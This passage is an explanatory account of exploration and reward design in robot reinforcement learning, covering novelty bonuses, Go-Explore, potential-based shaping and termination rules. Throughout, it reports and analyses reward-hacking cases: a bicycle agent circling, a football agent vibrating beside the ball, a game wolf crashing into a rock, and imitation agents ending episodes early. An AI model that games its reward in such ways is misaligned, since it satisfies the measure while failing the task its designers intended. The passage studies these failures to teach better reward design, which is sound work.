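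Georgiev and colleagues measured a similar difference on small grid mazes. Their comparison method first explored the whole maze by walking, without jumping, and then ran Dijkstra's algorithm on the resulting map. On one representative maze, it was about 135 times faster than Q-learning with ε = 0 and used about 23 times fewer actions. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Q-learning, which had the correct value for the starting position about halfway through its run. If Q-learning is timed only to that point, the comparison method was closer to 70 times faster.

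The same experiment shows that how much exploration a robot needs depends on what it is supposed to learn. With ε = 0, Q-learning found the best route from the start but never learned the correct values for the entire maze in 100 runs. With ε = 0.9, it learned them all correctly every time but took nearly twice as long. The purely greedy version (ε = 0) could find the goal because every step carried a penalty, which made untried actions look better, as in the corridor. However, these mazes were deterministic and had few enough states to list, and a learner controlling a walking robot has no such list.

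### Paying for novelty

A designer who cannot make a map can pay the learner for reaching unfamiliar states. The simplest novelty bonus counts visits:

r′ = r + β/√N(s)

N(s) is the number of visits to state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit to a state adds a reward of 1, the fourth adds 0.5 and the hundredth adds 0.1. Because unfamiliar states bring extra reward, a learner using ordinary reinforcement learning will seek them out. The bonus for a state shrinks with repeated visits, unlike the fixed penalty of −1 per action.

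Counting fails when the state is a camera image, because two images are almost never identical. Many methods therefore use prediction error to measure unfamiliarity. In some, a network learns to predict what the robot will observe next, and the bonus is the size of its error. In random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues proposed in 2018, a network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce them. The second network's error is small on familiar observations and large on new ones, so it can serve as the bonus.

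Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley removed the goal from the search altogether. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved controllers for a simulated wheeled robot in a maze, repeatedly keeping and mutating those that scored best. Scoring controllers by how close they finished to the exit favoured those that ended up in a dead end near it. Novelty search instead scored controllers by how far they finished from where others had finished. Once many had ended up in the dead end, finishing there scored poorly, and controllers that got around the wall scored better. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, and scoring by closeness succeeded in 3. But when Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search usually failed too.

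A bonus for novelty relies on the novelty running out, so an agent can get stuck where it never does. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the case of an agent that stops in front of a television showing random images. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Peter Whidden describes an agent that ran into this problem while learning to play the video game *Pokémon Red*. His program kept a collection of shrunken screen images. Whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them, the agent received a reward and the program added the screen to the collection.

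At first this worked, and the agent quickly found its way out of the starting room. Then it stayed in one part of the first town, where the flowers and water were animated and people walked about. Their combinations kept producing screens unlike any in the collection, so standing there earned more reward than going on to the next town. As in the example of the loop and the dock, the agent kept collecting reward without moving on, but here the reward was for novelty instead of 1 per move.

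Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for how much a screen had to differ to count as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap required a reward for novelty, random animation and an agent that observed raw pixels. An agent that perceived only that flowers were present would have avoided this trap, though it might have found another source of novelty in what it did perceive. Moving leaves or passing traffic can cause the same problem for a robot with a camera. Setting the threshold much higher isn't a complete solution, because the robot could then miss a small change that matters, such as a door coming unlatched.

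### Go-Explore

Novelty bonuses can also fail when nothing in the world is random. Suppose a robot faces two long corridors and starts with the left one. It uses up the bonus in the first half, then happens to turn into the right-hand corridor. The second half of the left corridor remains unexplored, but the robot no longer earns a bonus on the way back to it. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues call this detachment in *First return, then explore* (2021), which presents the completed version of Go-Explore.

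They call a related problem derailment. Reaching a distant frontier may take a precise sequence of moves, and the random actions the learner takes to explore can throw it off course. If the route takes 100 exact moves and each action has a 5% chance of being a random error, the chance of arriving is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

Go-Explore deals with both by remembering promising states and returning to them before it explores. It keeps an archive of cells, each of which groups similar states together. For Atari video games, the program shrinks the screen to a coarse grey image, and screens that look the same at that resolution share a cell. Each cell has a record of a route to it, the score along that route and a saved state of the game. The program then repeats these steps:

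1. It picks a cell, favouring those it has seldom visited.
2. It restores the saved game and takes a burst of mostly random actions.
3. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces the record of an old cell if the new route has a higher score or is shorter.

This phase needs no neural network. It produces a list of actions that works only if the game unfolds in exactly the same way, so a second phase trains a policy that still works despite disturbances. Training begins near the end of a successful route, where the reward is close, and the starting point moves backward as the policy improves.

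The standard test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must cross a room full of hazards to reach the first reward. The deep Q-network, a well-known learner from 2015, had scored zero on it. Go-Explore averaged about 44,000 points, compared with about 12,000 for the best earlier method under the same form of evaluation. On *Pitfall*, where comparable methods had not scored above zero, it averaged about 7,000. When the researchers defined cells using knowledge of the game, such as the room number and the keys the player held, the average on *Montezuma's Revenge* rose to about 1.7 million, above the human record of about 1.2 million. The higher average is weaker evidence of general exploration, because people had told the program which differences between states mattered.

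Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm received a reward only when the object was in the right place. A standard policy-gradient learner found no reward, even with a novelty bonus, while Go-Explore found ways to put the object on each of the four shelves.

Go-Explore depends on a good choice of cells. If the cells are too fine, every frame of an animation counts as a new place, and the archive fills with nearly identical states. Cells that are too coarse may lead the program to treat a locked door and an open one as the same state. The method also relies on restoring saved states, which is impossible with a physical robot. Another version that has been tested trains a policy to travel back to a chosen cell instead. This removes the need to restore states,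 but the robot must also learn how to return.

### Shortening the search for robots

Most robot learning in 2026 is designed to avoid such a long search for the first reward. The reward for the four-legged Open Ant, for instance, measures progress, so even a clumsy first movement can produce a useful signal. Georgiev and colleagues observe that designers often adjust rewards in this way until they get the behaviour they want. Such additions to the reward can change which policy is best, unless they take a form called potential-based shaping.

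Engineers can also divide motion planning between reinforcement learning, which supplies short movements, and a planner, which uses its model to search for a long route that combines them. Another option, which Whitehead mentioned in 1991, is to give the robot an approximate controller at the start. Researchers now often get such a controller by training a network to imitate human demonstrations, so that trial and error begins near behaviour that already works sometimes.

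Parallel simulation makes the remaining search easier, because each copy of the robot can start from a different state, but the search is still necessary. If no copy ever opens the latch, the policy learns nothing from a reward for opening it. Dharna and colleagues expect that agents will still need some form of curiosity for such problems.

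## Rewarding progress on the first learning robots, 1994 to 2003

A physical robot has to search in real time. At one action per second, the slowest random search in Whitehead's model, 1.1 million steps, would take about thirteen days of continuous driving to reach the first reward. Researchers in the early 1990s could not run thousands of simulated copies of a robot in parallel, so most tasks with a sparse reward were impractical.

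Designers therefore began to reward partial progress, an idea from animal training. A trainer who wants a pigeon to turn a full circle first rewards a slight turn, then only larger ones. Psychologists call this shaping, and in reinforcement learning an extra reward for partial progress is called a shaping reward. The trainer stops rewarding slight turns once the pigeon can turn further, but a shaping reward usually stays in the reward function throughout training.

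### Rewards for events and for progress

*Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (Mataric, 1994) described mobile robots that learned to collect small pucks and carry them home. In experiments with a group of four, each robot had a few ready-made behaviours, such as wandering and heading home, and could check a few conditions, such as whether it was holding a puck. It had to learn which behaviour suited each combination of conditions, a far smaller problem than learning motor commands.

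Mataric rewarded several events rather than only a finished delivery. Picking up a puck or dropping it at home gave a positive reward, and dropping it elsewhere gave a negative one. She also added progress estimators, which scored a behaviour while it was still running. A robot carrying a puck, for example, received a positive signal for getting closer to home and a negative one for getting farther away. The estimators could also interrupt a behaviour that was making no progress, so that the robot did not wait for an event that might never happen.

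Mataric compared the learned policies with a correct policy she had worked out by hand. Robots that used Q-learning with a single reward for delivery learned the least of the correct policy. Rewarding several events improved the result, and adding the progress estimators improved it further.

### The circling bicycle and the vibrating footballer

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning whose updates use the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best available one. λ sets how quickly a record of recent actions fades. The 1983 pole balancer kept a similar record.

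In Randløv and Alstrøm's first experiments, the agent received a reward for driving towards the goal but no punishment for driving away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm acknowledged that their reward function had rewarded this behaviour. They later solved the combined task of balancing and reaching the goal.

Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns 1 for every metre the bicycle gets closer, with no penalty for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer on one half of each lap and 60 metres farther away on the other, so each lap earns 60. After 17 laps the agent has collected 1,020, more than the 1,000 it would earn by riding to the goal, and it can keep circling. This calculation ignores discounting. With heavy discounting, the straight ride would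 be worth more because it earns reward on every metre, so circling is most attractive to an agent that counts later rewards almost fully.

The other well-known case comes from simulated football. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) recount how designers rewarded a player for touching the ball, since a team needs possession to score. The player learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. If a touch earned 0.1 and a goal earned 10, a hundred touches would be worth as much as a goal and be much easier to get.

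Both agents, like the robot beside its dock, had found a loop that gave more reward than finishing the task, so a smaller shaping reward would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

### Which shaping rewards are safe

Ng and colleagues asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer starts by giving every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. It works like height on a map, with higher ground where the designer thinks the agent should go. The shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

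F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem says that, whatever numbers the designer chooses for Φ, a policy is optimal for the reward r + F exactly when it is optimal for r alone. To see why, take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last. If G is the return without shaping, the return with shaping is

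G′ = G − Φ(s₀) + γᴺΦ(s_N)

Grześ (2017) writes the sum in this form in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. The last term shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change the state it starts in, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

The same argument applies from any later state. After the agent takes action a in state s, its expected return is Q(s, a) − Φ(s) instead of Q(s, a). The shift is the same for every action in s, so the best action stays the best. Klassen (2016) points out in the teaching slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal. If γ is 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state and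 that this state has a potential of zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an extra reward cannot be written as a difference of potentials, then there is some environment, with some task reward, in which every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is suboptimal without it. The circling bicycle provides an example, since it receives an extra reward of 60 for a lap that ends where it began. Suppose the task itself subtracts 59 per lap for the energy used and gives no reward for riding. Standing still is then optimal for the task, but with the extra reward each lap results in a net reward of 1.

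This converse applies when a designer wants a guarantee for every possible environment. In a particular environment, a shaping reward of another form may do no harm. For example, a reward for touching the ball would be safe if the rules allowed each player only one touch and the reward were small compared with the reward for a goal.

### The bicycle again, with a potential

For the bicycle, the designer can set Φ to minus the distance to the goal in metres. With γ = 1, the agent then gains 1 for every metre it moves toward the goal and loses 1 for every metre it moves away.

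| Route | Reward for approach only | Reward with Φ = −distance |
|---|---|---|
| One lap of a 30-metre circle | 60 | 60 − 60 = 0 |
| Straight to the goal, 1,000 metres away | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 17 laps, then straight to the goal | 2,020 | 1,000 |

The circle now earns nothing, and every route to the goal earns the same 1,000.

With discounting, a bicycle can earn shaping rewards by standing still. If γ is 0.99 and the bicycle is 1,000 metres from the goal, it receives −990 + 1,000 = +10 on every step, for a discounted total of 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000. Riding to the goal or circling forever gives the same total, so shaping favours none of these behaviours and the best one depends only on the task's own reward.

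The theorem permits any potential, but some speed up learning much more than others. The ideal potential for each state is its value under the best policy. In the corridor with the charger, those values were 6.2, 8 and 10 for tiles 3, 4 and 5. Using these as potentials, rolling right from tile 3 gives a total reward of −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 6.2 = 0, while rolling left from tile 4 gives −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 − 8 = −3.42. The best action always scores 0 and every worse action scores less, so the robot only has to look one step ahead. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) similarly explain that good shaping helps by shortening the "reward horizon", which is how far ahead the learner has to look.

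A designer who already knew those values would not need learning, so in practice Φ is a rough guess at them. Ng and colleagues tried this on a grid where each move gave a reward of −1. Moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated a square's value as minus its distance to the goal in moves, divided by 0.8. Using this estimate as Φ sped up learning considerably, and so did using half of it. In a second task, the agent had to collect flags in order, and a potential based on the number collected also helped.

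### Starting values and the ends of episodes

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that this kind of shaping amounts to a choice of starting values for a learner with a table of Q-values. He compared a learner that starts with the values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward with one that starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward.

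Suppose both go through the same first step, from s to s′ with reward r. The first learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

The second learner has no shaping term, but its estimates for s′ are higher by Φ(s′) and its old estimate for s is higher by Φ(s), so its error is the same. Both tables then change by the same amount, so the errors stay equal throughout learning. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Greedy, ε-greedy and soft-max policies depend only on the differences between action values, so the two learners behave identically.

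Shaping thus has the same strengths and weaknesses as starting values. Koenig and Simmons had shown that optimistic values make the search for a goal tractable, while values that are too low can make it exponentially long. Distance is therefore a poor potential in a maze like Lehman and Stanley's, which has a dead end near the exit. The theorem guarantees that the best policy still goes around the wall, but it sets no limit on how long the robot will take to find that policy.

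Wiewiora suggested that a designer who stores value estimates in a table could use the potentials as the initial estimates and leave the reward unchanged. This is harder when a neural network estimates the values, because the designer can't set its output for each state separately, and he expected shaping to remain useful for continuous states.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the benefit of shaping still depends on the starting Q-values and the task's own rewards. For example, when the bicycle is 1,000 metres from the goal and γ = 0.99, riding a metre closer gives +10.99 and riding a metre away gives +9.01. If all Q-values start at zero, the first action the agent tries looks better than the untried ones, even if it took the bicycle the wrong way. Adding 1,000 to every potential changes these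 rewards to +0.99 and −0.99, which are much more useful early in learning.

The other limit is that the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't vanish when an episode ends. Grześ gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second. But with shaping, the first gives 1,000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.1.

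The remedy is to treat the potential as zero in whatever state the episode ends, even if it ends because time runs out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. This restores the guarantee, but it can produce a very large shaping reward or penalty on the last step. Suppose the bicycle falls 900 metres from the goal. With Φ = −distance and γ = 1, the shaping reward for that step is 0 − (−900) = +900. The shaping rewards total 1,000 whether the agent falls or reaches the goal, so it gains nothing by falling. But an untrained learner still receives a large bonus for the fall, and it can learn that reaching the goal is better only from the task's own reward. If the designer adds 1,000 to all the other potentials, a fall at the same place gives −100, but riding the last metre to the goal gives −999.

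### A bicycle robot in 2026

Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a real bicycle robot to jump onto tables, ride on one wheel and do front flips. The robot has a mass of 23.5 kilograms and is based on a child's push bike, with a heavy movable upper body in place of a rider. As in 1998, one of its policies learned to ride to a goal. These were the main terms of its reward function:

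| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| exp(−distance to the goal in metres) | 6 |
| Cosine of the angle between the direction of travel and the direction of the goal | 1.5 |
| Alive bonus, a constant reward for every step before termination | 10 |
| Square of any forward speed above 2.5 metres per second | −3 |
| Rate of turning | −0.1 |

The cosine is 1 when the robot rides directly towards the goal and −1 when it rides directly away from it. Riding in a circle at a steady speed far from the goal therefore earns about zero from this term, and the turning penalty lowers the total slightly. This removes the fault in the first 1998 reward.

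The reward is still not potential-based. The cosine ignores speed, so a robot that crept towards the goal and raced back would gain more from that term than it lost. The distance term rewards the robot at every step for being near the goal, while a potential-based term would reward it only for getting nearer. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compares these two forms on a humanoid robot. The potential-based form sped up learning only slightly, but its results depended less on the exact weights.

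Rewarding the bicycle robot for nearness means it gets the most reward at the goal. A robot that circles far away gets about 10 per step, nearly all of it from the alive bonus, while one that waits at the goal gets about 16. Reaching the goal does not end the episode, so the robot keeps collecting reward there. The distance term is worth about 2.2 at one metre but only 0.002 at eight metres. It therefore gives almost no guidance from far away, and at first the robot has to rely on the cosine term.

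Neither term is specific to jumping. Fahmi and colleagues placed the simulated robot inside a raised ring and the goal outside it, so the robot had to jump to reach the goal. Training with a fixed ring height failed. They then used a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that gets harder as the learner improves. The robot started on flat ground, and the ring grew higher each time it reached the goal and lower each time it didn't. Most of the penalties for jerky movements and high torques started only after 5,000 of the 30,000 training iterations.

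A curriculum is closer to the pigeon trainer's method than a permanent shaping reward is, because the easy successes stop once the learner has mastered them. The theorem does not cover curricula, since they change the environment instead of adding a reward. The training also took nearly two years of riding in total, spread across 4,096 simulated robots acting 50 times a second.

The finished policy succeeded in 94% of its jumps over single tables 75 centimetres and one metre high, including 15 consecutive jumps. It cleared two tables in a row, which it had never met in training, only 67% of the time. A version trained on two tables cleared three in half of its attempts. In all these tests the robot had a map of the tables made in advance, and cameras in the room tracked its position.

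For bunny hops and three-point turns, Fahmi and colleagues sketched a line for the robot to follow and rewarded the change in its distance to a target point at each step. This is nearly Ng and colleagues' formula with distance as the potential, but it omits the discount factor γ, which was 0.99 in training. For the front flip, they rewarded the robot for matching a recorded reference motion at every moment instead of for progress towards a goal, because they considered it often impractical to describe such a movement through shaping. Learning to imitate took 15,000 iterations, half as many as learning to jump.

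## Penalties that teach an agent to end the episode, 2016 to 2021

Adding the same number to every reward does not affect a one-step choice. But if the agent can end its own episode, the added number can determine whether it attempts the task at all.

### A constant added to every reward

Suppose an episode lasts T steps and the designer adds c to each reward. The return changes by

c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

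or by cT if γ is 1. The agent can influence this amount only through T, the length of the episode. With γ = 0.99 and c = −1, the return falls by 9.6 over 10 steps, by 63.4 over 100 steps and by almost exactly 100 over 1,000 steps. A negative constant therefore favours short episodes, and a positive one favours long episodes.

If the agent's actions can't end the episode, the episode length T is the same for every policy. Adding a constant to every reward then shifts all returns equally and doesn't change which policy is best. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy even when the agent can end the episode, because it scales all returns in proportion.

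In the corridor with the stairwell and the charger, a robot on tile 1 can fall down the stairs in one move, for a return of −10, or reach the charger in five, for a return of 3.1. Suppose the designer subtracts 5 from every reward. Each move between tiles now gives −6, the charger gives +5 and the fall gives −15. The route to the charger now has a return of −17.4, so the robot does better by falling down the stairs. On tile 3, both ends are three moves away, so the subtraction lowers both returns equally and the charger remains the better choice.

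Falling became the better option without being rewarded, because an agent receives no rewards or penalties after an episode ends. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual convention, which treats the end of an episode as entry into a state that the agent can never leave and that always gives zero reward. When continuing has a negative expected return, the agent therefore does better by ending the episode.

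The theorem on potential-based shaping shows how to fix this. Giving every state the same potential, −c/(1 − γ), produces a constant shaping reward of c. The theorem requires a potential of zero at the end of an episode, so the last step must add c/(1 − γ) instead of c. With γ = 0.99 and c = −1, the last step adds −100. The discounted additions then total −100 however long the episode lasts, so the agent gains nothing by ending it early.

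### The wolf that ran into a rock

In 2021 a game about a wolf and some sheep spread on Chinese social media. According to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, the wolf received +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a rock and −0.1 for every second. The designers first trained it for 20,000 iterations and found that it was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned to run into a rock, which ended its life and stopped the time penalty.

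Many people saw their own burnout in the wolf. One wrote that it explained why so many young people were no longer willing to work hard. Another compared the crash to *tangping*, or "lying flat", the choice to stop working overtime.

For example, suppose a crash takes 2 seconds. A chase takes 20 seconds, catches a sheep with probability p and ends the episode whether or not it succeeds. Without discounting, the expected returns are

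crash: −1 − 0.1 × 2 = −1.2

chase: 10p − 0.1 × 20 = 10p − 2

The wolf does better by running into the rock if its chance of a catch is below 8%. This threshold rises to 48% if the chase takes 60 seconds. If the chase takes 12 seconds or less, crashing is never better, because the time penalty it avoids is no larger than the penalty for hitting the rock.

An untrained wolf rarely catches anything, so crashing may have been its better option at first. But a wolf that crashes after two seconds gets no practice at chasing, and its chance of a catch stays low. Sdust, one of the designers, said in a video that the main problem was too little training. With more iterations, the wolf eventually learned to catch sheep.

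This is a designer's account, not a controlled comparison, but it fits the arithmetic. A wolf that catches a sheep in 90% of its 20-second chases has an average return of 7, far above the −1.2 for crashing. The best policy under this reward function was therefore the one the designers wanted, but training had become stuck on a worse one. Researchers call such a policy a local optimum because small changes to it lower the return, although a very different policy would raise it. Exploration can free the learner, since even an occasional catch brings much more reward than expected.

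If the sheep were so fast that even the best possible wolf caught one in only 5% of chases, chasing would return −1.5 on average. Crashing would then be the true optimum, and longer training would only make the wolf crash more reliably. The circling bicycle had this kind of fault when later rewards were discounted very little.

The wolf hits the rock in both cases, but a designer can tell them apart by comparing the return of the intended behaviour with the return the agent gets. If the intended behaviour scores higher, the search has failed, and more exploration, demonstrations or easier starting positions may help. If it scores lower, the designer has to change the rewards or the rules for ending the episode.

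### Death as a reward of zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved a similar result for ideal agents in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), five years before the wolf became famous. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run AIXI. They define death as the point when the environment stops sending the agent observations and rewards, so that it can take no further action.

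AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. For example, if all possible observations together have a probability of 0.97, the agent has a 3% chance of dying at that step. They prove that an agent that maximizes its return behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero. Nobody needs to program this zero, because the return has no further terms after death.

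Their next two theorems concern an agent that already knows how its environment works. If its rewards lie between 0 and 1, it avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has a value above zero. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, shifting the range to between −1 and 0, the agent seeks death whenever an action makes it certain. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.3 per step forever, with γ = 0.9. Its future is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, which is better than the zero it gets from dying. After the subtraction, it expects −0.7 per step, so its future is worth −7, which is worse than dying.

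Martin and colleagues found this surprising because such a shift makes no difference in the standard theory, where the probabilities add up to 1. The wolf's case was less clear-cut because its rewards had mixed signs, so its best choice depended on its skill.

AIXI has to learn about its environment from experience, and it observes only the steps it survives. Its estimate of the risk of death along its own path therefore falls toward zero, however dangerous that path is. It may still expect untried actions to be deadly. Martin and colleagues caution that agents people can build may behave differently.

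A simulated robot can learn from its own "deaths" because the program resets it after each fall and uses the record of the fall for training. But the return of one episode doesn't include the rewards of the next. If it did, the wolf would gain much less by crashing, since it would reappear a moment later and continue to incur the time penalty.

### Paying an agent to stay alive

The common remedy is to add a positive constant, the alive bonus, to the reward at each step. Suppose a legged robot has not yet learned to move forward and receives an energy penalty of 0.5 per step. Without discounting, its return is −10 if it staggers for 20 steps before falling and −2.5 if it falls after 5. An alive bonus of 1 changes these returns to +10 and +2.5, so the robot does better by staying up. If the bonus is too large, though, a robot may do best by standing still. Some designers of walking robots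 instead replace any negative total reward with zero.

A designer can also introduce an alive bonus by accident. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found one in adversarial imitation learning, a method that learns its reward function from an expert's demonstrations. A network called the discriminator compares the agent's behaviour with the expert's. For each state and action it produces a number D between 0 and 1, which is higher when the behaviour looks more like the expert's. Researchers had used several formulas to turn D into a reward:

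| Discriminator's output D | −ln(1 − D) | ln D | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas reward expert-like behaviour more than other behaviour. The first is never negative, so it always rewards the agent for prolonging the episode. The second is never positive, so it favours ending the episode soon. The third can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily identifies the agent's poor imitations, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

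Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first problem with an expert that goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. An agent could instead go to state 2, return to state 1, and then follow the expert's route. Once the discriminator has adjusted to this agent, moving from state 1 to state 2 gives a reward of 0.69, reaching the goal gives 1.10, and the step back gives about zero. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has a return of 2.44, so the agent gets more reward by repeating part of the demonstration than by going straight to the goal.

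One experiment tested what an agent can learn from a constant positive reward. It used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything, so every step earned the same reward of 0.69. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions directly. The reward contained no information about how to hop, but the agent could collect more of it by not falling. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the system has learned a good reward function.

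The same formula failed on a task that should end quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a particular block in as little time as possible, or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations, but the agent completely failed to imitate them.

Kostrikov and colleagues solved this by letting the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after termination. That state gets a high reward if the expert finishes early, because it then looks like expert behavior, but an agent that has fallen gets a low reward if the expert rarely falls. With this change, the arm quickly learned from the same kind of demonstrations.

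*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that the solution does not account for tasks where an episode can end in several ways, only some of which complete the task. For example, if finishing the task and knocking the block off the table both lead to the same terminal state, the agent receives the same reward for that state whether it succeeded or failed.

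### Ending the episode at a fall

When rewards are positive, ending an episode punishes the agent, because it loses all the reward it could still have received. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) relied on this to teach simulated characters to imitate recorded human movements such as backflips and kicks. At each step, the character received a reward between 0 and 1 for matching the recording. If its torso or head touched the ground, the episode ended and the character received no further reward.

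A full episode lasted 20 seconds, with 30 decisions per second. A character that fell after 2 seconds therefore lost 540 further rewards of up to 1 each, although the reward function contained no penalty for falling. Peng and colleagues also trained characters without this rule and compared the average returns, scaled so that 1 was the maximum:

| Skill | Trained with termination at a fall | Trained without it |
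|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spin kick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |

Peng and colleagues switched the rule off for these final tests, so it could not lower any character's score directly. Some characters trained without the rule fell down and mimed the movement while lying on the ground, which still matched the recording well enough to earn some reward. Most of the figures come from a single training run, but the team observed consistent behaviour across several.

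Termination also improves the training data. An untrained character falls almost immediately, and if the episode continues, most of the data comes from it struggling on the floor. Dharna and colleagues describe a related credit-assignment problem. If a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the ground, the penalties for thrashing lower the return that the learner attributes to the good steps. Ending the episode at the fall keeps those penalties out of the return.

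*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) tried two rules for ending an episode with a simulated humanoid. One ended it when the head came within 0.9 metres of the feet, and the other when the head came within 1.1 metres of the ground. The paper reported that learning tended to be sensitive to the termination condition, as well as to the reward function, the algorithm and the network's starting weights.

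A height limit can also exclude behaviour that the designer never thought of. Dharna and colleagues recount a case in which Batra and colleagues removed the limit for a simulated humanoid. Batra and colleagues' algorithm, described in 2024, looked for many different ways of moving forward and sorted them by the share of time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that the humanoid could not move forward without either foot ever touching the ground. Without the limit, it fell over at once and slid along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground.

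The humanoid was rewarded for moving forward, and only the height limit had required it to stay upright. The example shows that a termination rule can define part of the task, even if its purpose was to save computing time. An ordinary learner might not find the same movement, because this algorithm was designed to search for unusual ones.

Some designers now add termination rules to exclude such solutions. Soenessardien, Przystupa and Luck (2026), in *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid to keep one foot on a rolling board and push with the other. An episode ended if the foot on the board shifted more than 5 centimetres, if both feet stood on the board, or if the trunk sank below 40 centimetres. Early in training, most episodes ended because the foot shifted. Later, more of them ended because the board had travelled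 beyond a limit of 1.4 metres. The same rules led the robot first to keep its stance and then to move the board.

By the end of training, the board's average forward speed was 0.27 metres per second across three runs, and episodes lasted about 10 of a possible 20 seconds. Soenessardien and colleagues did not remove the rules one at a time, so it is unclear which were necessary. The distance limit differs from the other rules because a robot that reaches it may be riding well. If the learning algorithm treats this ending like a fall, the robot loses its future rewards for moving the board and has a reason to ride more slowly.

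### When only the clock has run out

Time limits create the same difficulty. Almost every simulated task stops after a fixed number of steps, often 1,000, so that the agent can start again from a new state. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays up, γ is 0.99, and it has learned to stay up indefinitely. Its state is then worth 100. If the time limit ends the episode and the program treats this as a fall, the value of the next state becomes zero and the temporal-difference error is

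δ = 1 + 0.99 × 0 − 100 = −99

When time runs out, the learner receives the same punishment as if the robot had fallen, although the robot did nothing wrong. If the reward were instead −1 per step and the value −100, the error would be +99, and the learner would strengthen whatever the robot was doing at that moment.

Pardo and colleagues argue that if the time limit exists only for the convenience of training, the learner should keep using its estimate for the state in which the episode stopped. The error in the first example is then 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0, so the learner changes nothing. They trained Hopper this way in episodes of only 200 steps, and the resulting policy could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) confirmed the benefit on other simulated bodies. The improvement was especially large for Ant and for HalfCheetah, a two-legged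 runner, because their episodes reach the time limit more often.

If the time limit is part of the task, as in a contest to travel as far as possible in a given time, the agent needs to know how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can stay put for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap. The jump gives +1, but every later step in the trap gives −1. The best policy is to wait and jump on the last step, which an agent cannot learn if it cannot tell the steps apart.

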